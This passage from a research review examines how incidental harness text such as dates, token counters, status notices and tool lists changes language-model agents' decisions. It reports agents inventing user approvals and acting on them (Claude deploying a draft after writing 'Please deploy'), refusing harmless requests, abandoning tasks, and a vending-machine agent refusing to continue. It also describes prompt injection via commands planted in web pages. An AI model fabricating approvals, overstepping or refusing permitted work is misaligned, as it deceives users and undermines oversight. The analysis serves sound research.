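The best-known claim about irrelevant dates is that ChatGPT does less work in December, as people do. Complaints of this kind spread in late 2023, and OpenAI acknowledged them but said the change was not intentional, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Developer Rob Lynch tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one set in December. The May answers averaged 4,298 in length and the December answers averaged 4,086, about 5% shorter.

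DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that the researcher Ian Arawjo objected to Lynch's statistical test because the lengths were not normally distributed, and that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. With samples this large, that objection alone would not usually overturn such a clear result. The bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two system prompts, one dated in May and one in December. If any change of date can alter a model's answers, Lynch would need to test several dates from each season to show that December matters.

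Two recent studies show that changing the date alters answers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date, repeating the test with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 on mathematics, where the largest gap was 14.4. These gaps overstate the typical effect of a date, because the best and worst of 366 results will be far apart even if most are close together. The mathematics gaps are nearly all multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the test had about 132 questions and that the largest gap was 19 of them.

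Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that no season or date consistently improved scores. A date that raised one model's score was as likely to lower another's. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the date moved scores about as much as rewording the system prompt. GPT-5.1's scores, tested over one week in December 2025, also varied by up to 4 points on one set of questions, although repeated runs on the same date gave identical scores.

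*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured how changing the date affects individual answers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs with the same date were identical and any difference had to come from the date. Across six open models and four sets of questions, switching from one date to another within 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The overall score typically moved by only 2.3 points because most of the changes canceled out. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once (4.2%).

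An irrelevant date therefore seems to act mostly as noise. It probably affects users less than ordinary randomness does. In the harness study described earlier, about one in eight pairs of identical coding runs had different outcomes. Dates far from the present can have a larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B refused 6% of harmless requests with a normal date and 18% to 22% with certain dates far in the past or future, such as one in 1963. Llama's template also includes a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and its refusals often included doubts about the date. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a significant rise in refusals in any of the six models.

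Timestamps that change during a task can cause similar problems. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tested an assistant that watches a video and decides when to speak. Doubling or halving all the timestamps between the frames made one version more likely to speak when it should have stayed silent, even though the images were the same. This version was reacting to unfamiliar numbers, not to what they meant. Another version, trained on paired examples in which elapsed time did not reveal the answer, was almost unaffected.

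There is much less evidence about the effect of the hour of the day. Reports that Claude tells people to go to bed, sometimes in the morning, are still anecdotal, as are most claims that the date or hour changes a model's tone or advice. Researchers could easily run a controlled test by sending the same request for advice many times with the clock set to 08:30, 15:00 and 23:30, and having people rate the replies without seeing the time.

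Zahran and colleagues recommend that evaluations use a fixed date and report it with the results. None of the eleven widely used evaluation systems they examined fixes the date by default. A deployed agent usually needs the real date, so its developers can't simply freeze or remove it. But *ChronoState* (2026) explores supplying elapsed time outside the visible text.

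## Do budget counters and status notices make agents stop early?

To use a budget notice well, an agent must estimate how many tokens, tool calls or minutes the remaining work will take. Suppose a research agent has 20,000 tokens left, three unread files of about 5,000 tokens each, and a 2,000-token report to write. It can read all three files and still finish the report. With only 10,000 tokens left, it should read one file, write the report and mention the two files it skipped. If the agent wrongly expects each file to take 20,000 tokens, it may give up in both cases, even though the notice is accurate.

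In most controlled tests, budget counters made agents use more of their budget or stop just before it ran out. The evidence that agents stop too early comes from engineers' accounts and from experiments that did not compare runs with and without a counter.

### Claude's token counters

Developers who build on Claude can set a task budget, a token allowance for a whole job. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that Anthropic's server then inserts a running countdown that only the model sees. The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. Each token counts once, even though the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check some software for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a tool call, which leaves 95,000. The tool's result takes 2,800 and the next step 4,000, which leaves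 88,200. Another result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000.

The countdown is advisory, so Claude can exceed it. Anthropic warns that a budget far too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, may lead Claude to decline the task, cut it down or stop with a partial result. That can be a reasonable response. Claude can also stop early because of a bookkeeping mistake. If the developer's program resends the full conversation and also subtracts past spending from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up while it still has tokens left. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget near the top of that range. It does not report how often either problem occurs.

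Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also receive token counts automatically. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the server puts the size of their context window (200,000 tokens) in the system prompt and adds a line after each tool call, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". A tag marks the line as a system warning, even though more than four fifths of the window is free in this example. As of November 2026, no other Claude models receive these lines, and Anthropic is phasing out Sonnet 4.5.

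### Counters in controlled tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Without a budget counter, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches and between one and two page visits. It stopped because it had settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck. Adding a counter after each tool result raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. When the limit was 10, the counter also raised Gemini's searches from 7.9 to 8.5 and its page visits from 0.6 to 1.1. However, the counter came with advice on using the budget and a line telling the agent to make the best use of its resources, so some of the gain may come from the encouragement. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may respond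 differently.

A counter can also get an agent to answer in time. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models up to eight actions to answer a question. Their search tool sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The control prompt said that the model could answer from memory. The budget condition also stated the limit, showed a counter and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Success was higher in the budget condition, rising from 21% to 33% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52% to 58% for Qwen3-32B.

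The models often waited until the limit to answer. When the search tool never worked, the three smallest models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last allowed action. After Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, those answers moved to the sixteenth action, and the models made about twice as many tool calls without succeeding more often. When asked, the models judged the failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, so they had enough information to stop sooner. The counter showed how long they could continue, but seeing it didn't lead them to consider whether continuing was worthwhile.

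Agents that manage a budget badly can lose work when it runs out. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness cut off 21 of 60 runs at a limit of 5 million tokens, and some agents did much better when allowed to continue.

### Giving up on a puzzle

Some models abandon tasks because they supposedly lack the tokens to finish. The software company Cognition coined the term "context anxiety" for how Sonnet 4.5 behaved near its token limits. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) defines it as models worrying about whether they can solve a task within their token limits although they have enough tokens. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. The researchers looked for statements in a model's written reasoning, such as that the answer would be too long to write out.

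The main task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 12 take 4,095. Six models from 2025 attempted 270 puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and had to write out every move. Language model judges then sorted the failures into those where the model gave up, citing a lack of room, and those where it tried and failed.

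| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. Models overestimated by about 24% when their reasoning showed context anxiety and underestimated by about 19% when it didn't. They conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But the models were estimating the length of answers they had already finished, so these estimates can't have caused them to give up. A model that overestimates the length of a finished answer may also overestimate the work ahead, but the experiment didn't test this.

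In *BAGEN* (2026), by contrast, agents making forecasts during a task more often underestimated than overestimated how much budget the rest of the task would need. Stopping a run as soon as the agent predicted that it couldn't finish within the limit saved a lot of budget on failed runs, and for most models it rarely ended a run that would have succeeded.

Some of the models that gave up on the Tower of Hanoi were also right that the solution wouldn't fit within the token limit. The Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. A 10-disk solution needs only about 26,000, so the limit is a much weaker reason for giving up on it.

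Igbinedion and colleagues compared puzzles of the same size and adjusted for differences between models. When the reasoning showed context anxiety, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower and correct answers were about 54% longer. In a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid, accuracy was again lower but correct answers were shorter, so the effect on length seems to depend on the task. The judges also made mistakes, finding context anxiety in about a fifth of the cases where human readers saw none and missing it in about a fifth of the cases where readers saw it.

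The remedy was to train a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no context anxiety. On 5-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, the rate of context anxiety fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83% (two more puzzles out of 30). Training on all correct solutions, including those with context anxiety, instead lowered accuracy to 47%. Filtering made less difference on the smallest grids, where accuracy rose from 3% to 30% with filtering and to 23% without it.

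The experimenters added no budget notices, so models can evidently misjudge their limits without them. A counter might have corrected the mistake or made it worse.

### Compacting too early

An agent that wrongly thinks it is short of room may also compact its conversation too soon and lose details it still needs. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four current models in NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source harness. The models decided when to compact and which parts of the conversation to compact. They had a live indicator of how full the context was, an instruction to consider compacting only when it was 85% full, and a warning when they approached the limit. The main test had 90 questions about US federal finances that required searching a large collection of documents.

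Removing the 85% instruction made several models compact much earlier. With a 128,000-token budget, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from about 84% of the budget to 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40% with a 256,000-token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction but did so regularly without it, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less.

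At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with ordinary compaction by the harness, a loss of about seven of the 90 questions. GPT and Opus had no comparable loss. The compaction method also differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the missing instruction alone.

Letting models compact their own context can also help when space is short. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT answered 56% of the questions when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness managed it. Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety", but the agent continues to work, so it is less serious than giving up.

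The experiment kept the usage indicator the same and varied only the advice about it. It shows that without a stated threshold, the usage level at which a model acts depends on the model, and some act when usage is still very low. Developers can fix this by adding one sentence that tells the model when to act.

The warning near the limit may have caused some early stopping. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus usually gave a final answer after its first warning, while the other models usually compacted. When budgets were small, Opus also scored lower than it did with automatic compaction, which is consistent with answering too soon. But every run that neared the limit included the warning, so Opus might have answered then even without it.

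### Wrapping up long coding runs

The best-known account of early stopping is Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post about agents that build whole applications over several hours. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction was not enough to prevent this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still finish too early. The harness therefore used context resets, which started a new agent with an empty context window and a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets use extra tokens and time, and the new agent can lose anything the document leaves out.

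Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later described the behavior as gone in Opus 4.5 and the resets as "dead weight". Neither post reports how often either model stopped early.

Either the token counts or the model could explain the difference. Sonnet 4.5 receives the counts after every tool call and, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 does not, so switching to Opus 4.5 changed both the model and the notices. The lack of running updates might also explain why Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up on the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which involved no tools, but a short puzzle differs from hours of coding in many other ways.

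A better test would use a model that doesn't normally receive these counts. The model would do the same long build with no counter, with a placebo line of the same length, and with an accurate counter under two limits, both well above what the job needs. If it stopped sooner under the lower limit, the number itself would be affecting its decision to stop.

### Changed files

Status notices report events, such as a changed file or a finished background job. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes a controlled test of notices about changed files. An agent had to answer a question from a set of documents, at least one of which contained a false statement. After the agent read the false version, the experimenters restored the original. The agent's conversation still contained the outdated text, so it could answer correctly only if it discovered the change.

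In one condition, the harness added a short line naming the changed file. In another, the agent had a tool that showed what had changed, and it couldn't answer until it had seen the latest changes. In the last, the harness either updated the old text in the conversation or removed it and made the agent read the file again. The table shows correct answers out of 40.

| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Required check of the changes | Old text updated or removed |
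|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The notice raised the number of correct answers from 59 to 80 out of 120, a gain too large to put down to chance, though the experiment had no placebo. It did not make agents stop early, as the average number of steps fell only slightly for two models and rose slightly for the third. Instead, agents did too little in response. They still answered a third of the questions wrong, although all three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed. Agents did better when they saw the change than when they only knew that there had been one, much as specific corrections worked better than general reminders.

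### Finished jobs and exit codes

The evidence on notices about finished jobs is less direct. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks that involved subagents. The harness delivered the subagents' results either one at a time while the main agent was working or all together once every subagent had finished. All nine agents did worse when results arrived one at a time, with an average success rate of 26.0%, compared with 29.7% when results arrived together.

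One run shows how a notice might lead an agent to stop early. Qwen3.5 27B received a report that checked part of its work while another subagent had yet to deliver a required set of plans. Qwen gave its final answer, and the harness shut down that subagent before the plans arrived. When the results arrived together, Qwen completed the task. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the timing caused the failure. Their experiment also never let agents find the results without a notice, so it tests when to deliver results but not whether to announce them.

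*Gaia2* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents, could supply that control. It delivers notices at the start of each step, and experimenters can choose which events trigger them. Agents can also find changes by looking for them.

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero normally means success. Controlled experiments that show agents the same output with and without the exit code are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about what agents do when software tests pass, and it suggests that they continue for too long. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent whether it would submit its work when one of its own tests first passed. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its work already passed the hidden tests used for grading. An instruction to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed cut costs by only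 8.4%. A harness rule that ended runs based on the number of passing tests saved another 36%.

Trusting every success signal can also mislead an agent. Zeng and colleagues found one agent relying on a test that printed a failure message but didn't return a failing exit code. If a harness had shown only the exit code, the agent could have concluded that the test had passed.

Agents sometimes stop after a notice that they have seen only part of a file, but the evidence is again limited to individual incidents. In one run in *Agent in a Bottle*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked its task complete early after the harness cut off a file at 49 lines and told it how to read the rest. The model often stopped early anyway, so the notice may have had no effect.

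### The vending machine case

In a well-known older case, an agent misread a routine event. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business with $500 in starting money and a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. It tried to stock the machine too early, failed, and eventually declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. The harness repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission, but it refused because "the business is dead".

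The agent found the fee charges suspicious only because it had already misread the delivery date and wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. A notice that the goods were still in transit might have helped more than a better explanation of the fee. This run was not typical of the model, which earned more on average over five runs than any other model or the one human who tried the task.

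Gemini 1.5 Pro made a mistake closer to context anxiety when it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it still had about half its starting money. Backlund and Petersson did not test whether clearer notices would have prevented either mistake. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, they removed the daily fee. Sales did not increase, and the agent tended to keep waiting for the next day instead of working.

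## Why does harmless text change a model's decisions?

The effects described so far probably have more than one cause. A model may mistake who wrote a harness message, infer more from it than its author meant, or follow it over the user's request. It may be repeating patterns learned in training, or it may use the important text less effectively when there is more text around it. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, clearer labels would help a model that mistakes the source of a message, but they wouldn't fix a problem caused by the amount of text.

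### Mistaken source

Role tokens are the official marker of who is speaking. Writing style usually identifies the speaker too, because users make requests, tools return data, and the model's own reasoning has a recognizable style. A model can therefore learn to rely on style. If it does, it will give a harness message that sounds like a user the authority of a user, whatever the message's role, and rewording the message will affect the model's behavior more than moving it to another role.

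Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this inside the models. They placed each of a set of ordinary web text passages in the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. They recorded the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the token's role from those numbers. Because every passage appeared in every role, topic and style could not help the probe tell the roles apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter version with random tokens instead of passages.

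The trained probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues applied it to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and changed only the role tokens:

| Role tokens | Average probability that the probe gave "reasoning" for the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Whole conversation marked as user text | 85% |

In the last case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text, although it was officially labeled as user text. The result held for other roles and models. In 200 real conversations with each of four open models, users' messages scored 76% to 88% for "user" and no more than 20% for "tool", even when the role tokens marked them as tool output.

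Tokens also score lower as system text the further they are from the start of the input, and inserting system role tokens did not change this. This effect of position may help explain why some models ignore system messages placed after tool results.

The scores also predict behavior. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues planted the same unwanted command in a web page that an agent had to summarize, and varied only the text introducing the command. The agent followed the command 2% of the time when it scored lowest for "user" and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

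A probe can predict a model's behavior well without measuring what causes it. In a replication on the forum LessWrong, Mogford compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill, though cooling it would not cure them. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b, then tried to change the model's internal numbers directly while leaving the text alone. One method barely affected behavior, even when Mogford aimed it at compliance itself. A stronger method cut the model's compliance with 16 harmful requests from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. These tests therefore don't establish whether what the probe measures causes the behavior.

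One of the paper's authors replied that the probe only measures role confusion, and that the web page trials are the causal evidence because only the command's introduction varied. This is reasonable, but most user messages are instructions, so a "user" score may partly measure whether the model takes the text as an instruction. An introduction could change that without changing the model's view of who wrote the text. The author would count this as part of the role. The difference matters to a harness developer because a label naming the writer would correct a mistake about the source but might not stop the model from treating a notice as an order.

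Role tokens have some influence on behavior. The developer of OpenDev found that a model followed reminders more often when they were sent in the user role than in the system role, which shouldn't happen if only the style of the text mattered.

### When Claude takes its own words for the user's

Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases of a model mistaking who wrote a message involve no attacker. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos in it. When challenged, it insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

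Young, also on LessWrong, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did something similar while monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent wrote itself a message beginning with the word "Human" and then acted on it, sometimes changing how it monitored the runs. A commenter described a session in which Claude asked whether to save some changes. When a notice arrived that a subagent had finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" and started working before the user interrupted it.

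In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer first suggested that the harness, Claude Code, was labeling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure of itself. Harness faults can disorient a model. According to Anthropic, Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions during the bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. But Dwyer later added that people had reported the same mix-up in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and that it seemed to happen when a conversation neared the context window's limit.

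"Please deploy" also reads like a user's message, not like reasoning, so mislabeled reasoning is an unlikely source. Ye and colleagues count these cases as role confusion, in which Claude writes a line that sounds like a user's command and on later turns takes it for one. This explains why Claude believed the line came from the user, but not why Claude wrote it. Commenters on Young's post guessed that training had taught Claude to predict users' messages, or that something had gone wrong with the role tokens.

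The harness may still have contributed to the model inventing an approval. Some harnesses deliver status notices in the user role, where the answer to a model's question would normally appear. Two of Anthropic's updates to Claude Code suggest that the model and the harness both caused problems. Anthropic changed background task notices to state that no human input has occurred, so that Claude would not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This change tries to make the model's tendency to invent approvals harmless without removing it. Anthropic also fixed a harness error that treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input, which meant they could approve a pending action. For any single incident, the full token sequence would show whether the model or the harness was at fault. If the invented line is inside the assistant's turn, the harness labeled it correctly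 and the model misread it.

Models can also mistake a user's ideas for their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from users and found that the agents used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often when discussing it. This is weaker evidence of confusion, since anyone who accepts a suggestion may defend it in the first person. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) asked six models directly whether a word came from their own output or from outside. They identified their own words almost perfectly when the task made few demands on memory. After a delay the pattern reversed, and they identified outside words slightly better than their own. This fits the reports that mix-ups happen late in long sessions.

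### Implied relevance

People assume that others mention things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made this a principle of conversation. A listener who hears an apparently irrelevant remark looks for an interpretation that makes it relevant. Models learn from human writing, so they may well interpret harness messages the same way, even though those messages often aren't meant to request anything in particular. A model given a weather tool might then infer that its developers want it to help only with the weather.

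On this account, a message should do harm only if a reader could plausibly connect it with the request, and explaining what the message does not imply should undo the harm. The unneeded-tool experiment supports both predictions. Related tools led models to decline many easy questions, and adding an instruction that tools are optional recovered most of the lost answers. The instruction made the prompt longer, so prompt length cannot have been the main problem. However, it also told the models to answer directly, which might have helped regardless of why they had declined.

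Paturi and colleagues also suggest that tools closer to the question do more harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Geography fits the pattern well. The tool looked up facts about places, the questions included one about the capital of Australia, and the median model answered only 38% of them. But a unit converter is surely just as close to a question about how many metres are in a kilometre, and models lost the least on units of measurement, perhaps because the converter can answer such a question. Paturi and colleagues did not measure closeness separately from the results, so the pattern could partly be hindsight.

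Hagar's notes about a favorite publisher and a houseplant are better evidence that implied relevance matters, because they differed in little except relevance, and only the publisher notes had a clear effect. But implied relevance can't explain everything. Moving an irrelevant date by one day also changes some answers, even though no reader would infer anything about a mathematics problem from the date.

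### Conflict of authority

Providers train models to prioritize system instructions over users' requests, and users' requests over tool results. A harness message sent as a system instruction can therefore override what the user asked for. It can also lead the model to act against common sense, because the model can't ask the message's author what an ambiguous sentence meant. If this is the cause, the harm should depend on the exact wording, and the same sentence should do less harm in a role with less authority.

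Claude Code's malware reminder is the best example of wording changing a model's decisions, since it left out the condition that would have limited the refusals to malware. Milco describes another example in *Proceed Without Asking*. When Milco asked Claude Code why it kept doing things nobody had approved, it produced a paragraph that it attributed to its system prompt. The paragraph says that the agent is operating autonomously, that "the user is not watching in real time" and that stopping to ask a question will block the work. This is good advice for an overnight job, but it is false when the user is at the keyboard. If the agent believes it anyway, it will not ask questions that the user could answer in seconds. Milco's only evidence of what the prompt contains is the model's answer, and there is no comparison with a session that lacked the paragraph.

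A message can also do damage because the model believes it. According to *False "Hook Error" labels cause Claude to prematurely end turns*, a bug report on GitHub, Claude Code labeled every run of a hook "hook error", even the successful ones, which led Claude to end its turns early. The label contained no instructions, so it could affect Claude's behavior without carrying any authority. The user who filed the report recommends hiding such labels from the model, which can't repair a hook anyway.

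The evidence that a message's role affects a model's decisions is much weaker than the evidence that its wording does. Ye and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. Their own probes suggest this may be because models don't always represent a system message as one when it arrives late in a conversation. Developers who find a harmful reminder should therefore probably rewrite it before they try moving it to another role.

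### Training history

Two models can respond to the same message in opposite ways. In the unneeded-tool experiment, the same tool descriptions made some models lose most of their answers and others almost none. The difference must therefore come from the models, most likely from their training.

Paturi and colleagues mention training as one possible cause. BFCL, a widely used test of tool use, rewards a model for declining to call an irrelevant function, whether or not the model could have answered the question itself. A model trained on similar tasks could learn to respond to an unsuitable tool by declining. It would then fail easy questions because of this training, regardless of what the tool implies.

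Developers also train agents inside particular harnesses, and an agent may come to depend on the notices and formats it saw in training. In the test of agents told to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra was punctual far more often in Codex than in Claude Code. This fits the explanation, but the two set-ups differed in more than their messages. A clean test would be to train two copies of an open model on the same tasks, in harnesses that differ only in how they write their messages, and then swap the harnesses.

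Training against prompt injection may cause a different problem. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, from 2025, examines whether such training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorize known triggers. Ye and colleagues argue that current defenses rely on memorized patterns, and that this makes models handle harmless text worse. A model that can't tell who is speaking has to be suspicious of everything that resembles an attack, including real requests. For example, if it has learned that attackers ask it to upload files, it may hesitate when its user asks for an upload.

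A model may also distrust its own reasoning. In 2025, attackers could fool many models with text that imitated the models' reasoning. Newer closed models mostly resist this, and Ye and colleagues believe these models have learned to doubt any reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs, which could include some they produced themselves. This is an interpretation, and Ye and colleagues do not measure how often it happens. It is consistent with Anthropic's warning that hook text phrased as a system command can trigger Claude's defenses. If it is correct, false alarms should depend on how much a message looks like an attack, regardless of what it asks for.

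Training history is the hardest of these explanations to refute. Few providers publish enough about their training to show what a model has or hasn't seen, so researchers can attribute almost any odd reaction to training after the fact.

### Diluted attention

To produce each new token, a model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If the important token has score *s* and the others have scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its share is:

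share = e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + …)

Every added token makes the softmax denominator larger, by an amount that depends on the token's score. Suppose the important token scores 5. Adding a thousand unrelated tokens that each score −3 leaves it with 75% of the attention, while adding just two tokens that also score 5 leaves it with 33%. So extra text could do harm through its length or through its similarity to what the model needs.

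Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer input by itself makes models perform worse. They put filler between the facts of a problem and its question. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24%. They then tested larger models with 30,000 tokens of blank space instead, and the table shows the change in each model's scores in percentage points.

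| Model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

All but one of these changes are modest for so much filler. In the exception, Claude 3.5 answered about 15% of four-option questions correctly. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to pick an option.

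Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length is the cause. Liu tested whether five open models with up to 3 billion parameters could find one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in text of up to 32,000 tokens. With random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time, even at full length. When the filler consisted of similar sentences with other codes, it found the right code 11% to 21% of the time.

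Most of that loss came from sentences that gave the river itself a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. This limits what the experiment can show about attention, because if one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 1733, the question has no single right answer and even a perfect reader would have to guess. Liu found that the attention left on the target sentence predicted failure far better than length did, explaining 35% to 58% of the variation against 2% to 8%, but a reader with two equally good answers would also divide its attention between them.

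Liu also criticizes the filler. Du and colleagues had hidden the filler from the model while keeping the distance between facts and question, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated this test and got a similar drop, then hid the filler in the search for the code. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower the score at all. The hiding itself does harm, probably because it leaves a kind of gap that was absent from the model's training. Blank space causes a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral filler, and 36.0% with about the same amount of blank space. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore be an effect of unfamiliar input, which belongs under training history.

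Other experiments with irrelevant text also disagree:

- *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled passages from books before science and mathematics questions, and most models' accuracy stayed almost flat as the passages grew.
- *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of its inputs with sentences about green grass, and success rates stayed broadly similar. Markers identified the added text as irrelevant, a courtesy that harness messages seldom extend.
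- *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the passage containing the answer and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Its results agree with those of Du and colleagues that more text makes models less accurate.

All of this suggests that length does some harm, at least to older and smaller models, but only when the added text runs to thousands of tokens. Length might partly explain why older models struggled with lists of more than 300 tools, but it can't explain how a single tool description or a two-line reminder changes a model's behavior. Contradictions are a more realistic danger for harnesses because they can arise from very little text, though with Codex's outdated folder notices, the model can work out that the latest one is right.

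### A test to separate relevance from dilution

An unneeded tool list is both potentially misleading and extra text, so a loss of correct answers could come from implied relevance or from diluted attention. The obvious way to separate them is to use lists of equal length that differ only in how close their tools are to the question. Suppose a model gets 500 easy questions about the weather, first with no tools and then in each of these conditions:

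| Added text, always the same length | If implied relevance is the cause | If diluted attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forty weather tools | Many lost answers | Some lost answers |
| Forty currency tools | A clearly different loss | The same loss if length matters, a smaller one if similar text competes |
| The forty weather descriptions, quoted from another company's catalog | Few lost answers | The same loss as with the weather tools |

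Testing the currency tools alone wouldn't show why the added text changes a model's decisions. A model might treat them as irrelevant to the weather and ignore them, or it might treat the conversation as part of a currency app and refuse every weather question. Either would be a response to what the list implies. If both lists reduced performance equally, that would suggest length was the cause, but if the currency tools reduced it less, implied relevance and competition for attention would explain the result equally well.

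The catalog can distinguish between the two explanations. It contains the same words, so it should compete for attention just as much, but it doesn't describe the model's own job. If the model gives the lost answers again when the tool descriptions are only quoted, it was reacting to having the tools rather than to reading about them.

The result would be more reliable if the experimenter also asked 500 currency questions, so that each list is related to half of the questions and unrelated to the other half. Any peculiarity in the wording of one list would then affect both sides of the comparison. Reading the failed answers would also help, because a model that has misjudged its job will reply that it can only help with the weather, while a model that has lost track of the question is more likely to give a wrong answer.

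The test needs current models, which may lose far fewer answers than the older models Paturi and colleagues used. If a model answered 95% of 500 questions with one list and 92% with another, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0 to 6 percentage points, so confirming a small effect would take more than 500 questions.

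## Does a separate message role for the harness help?

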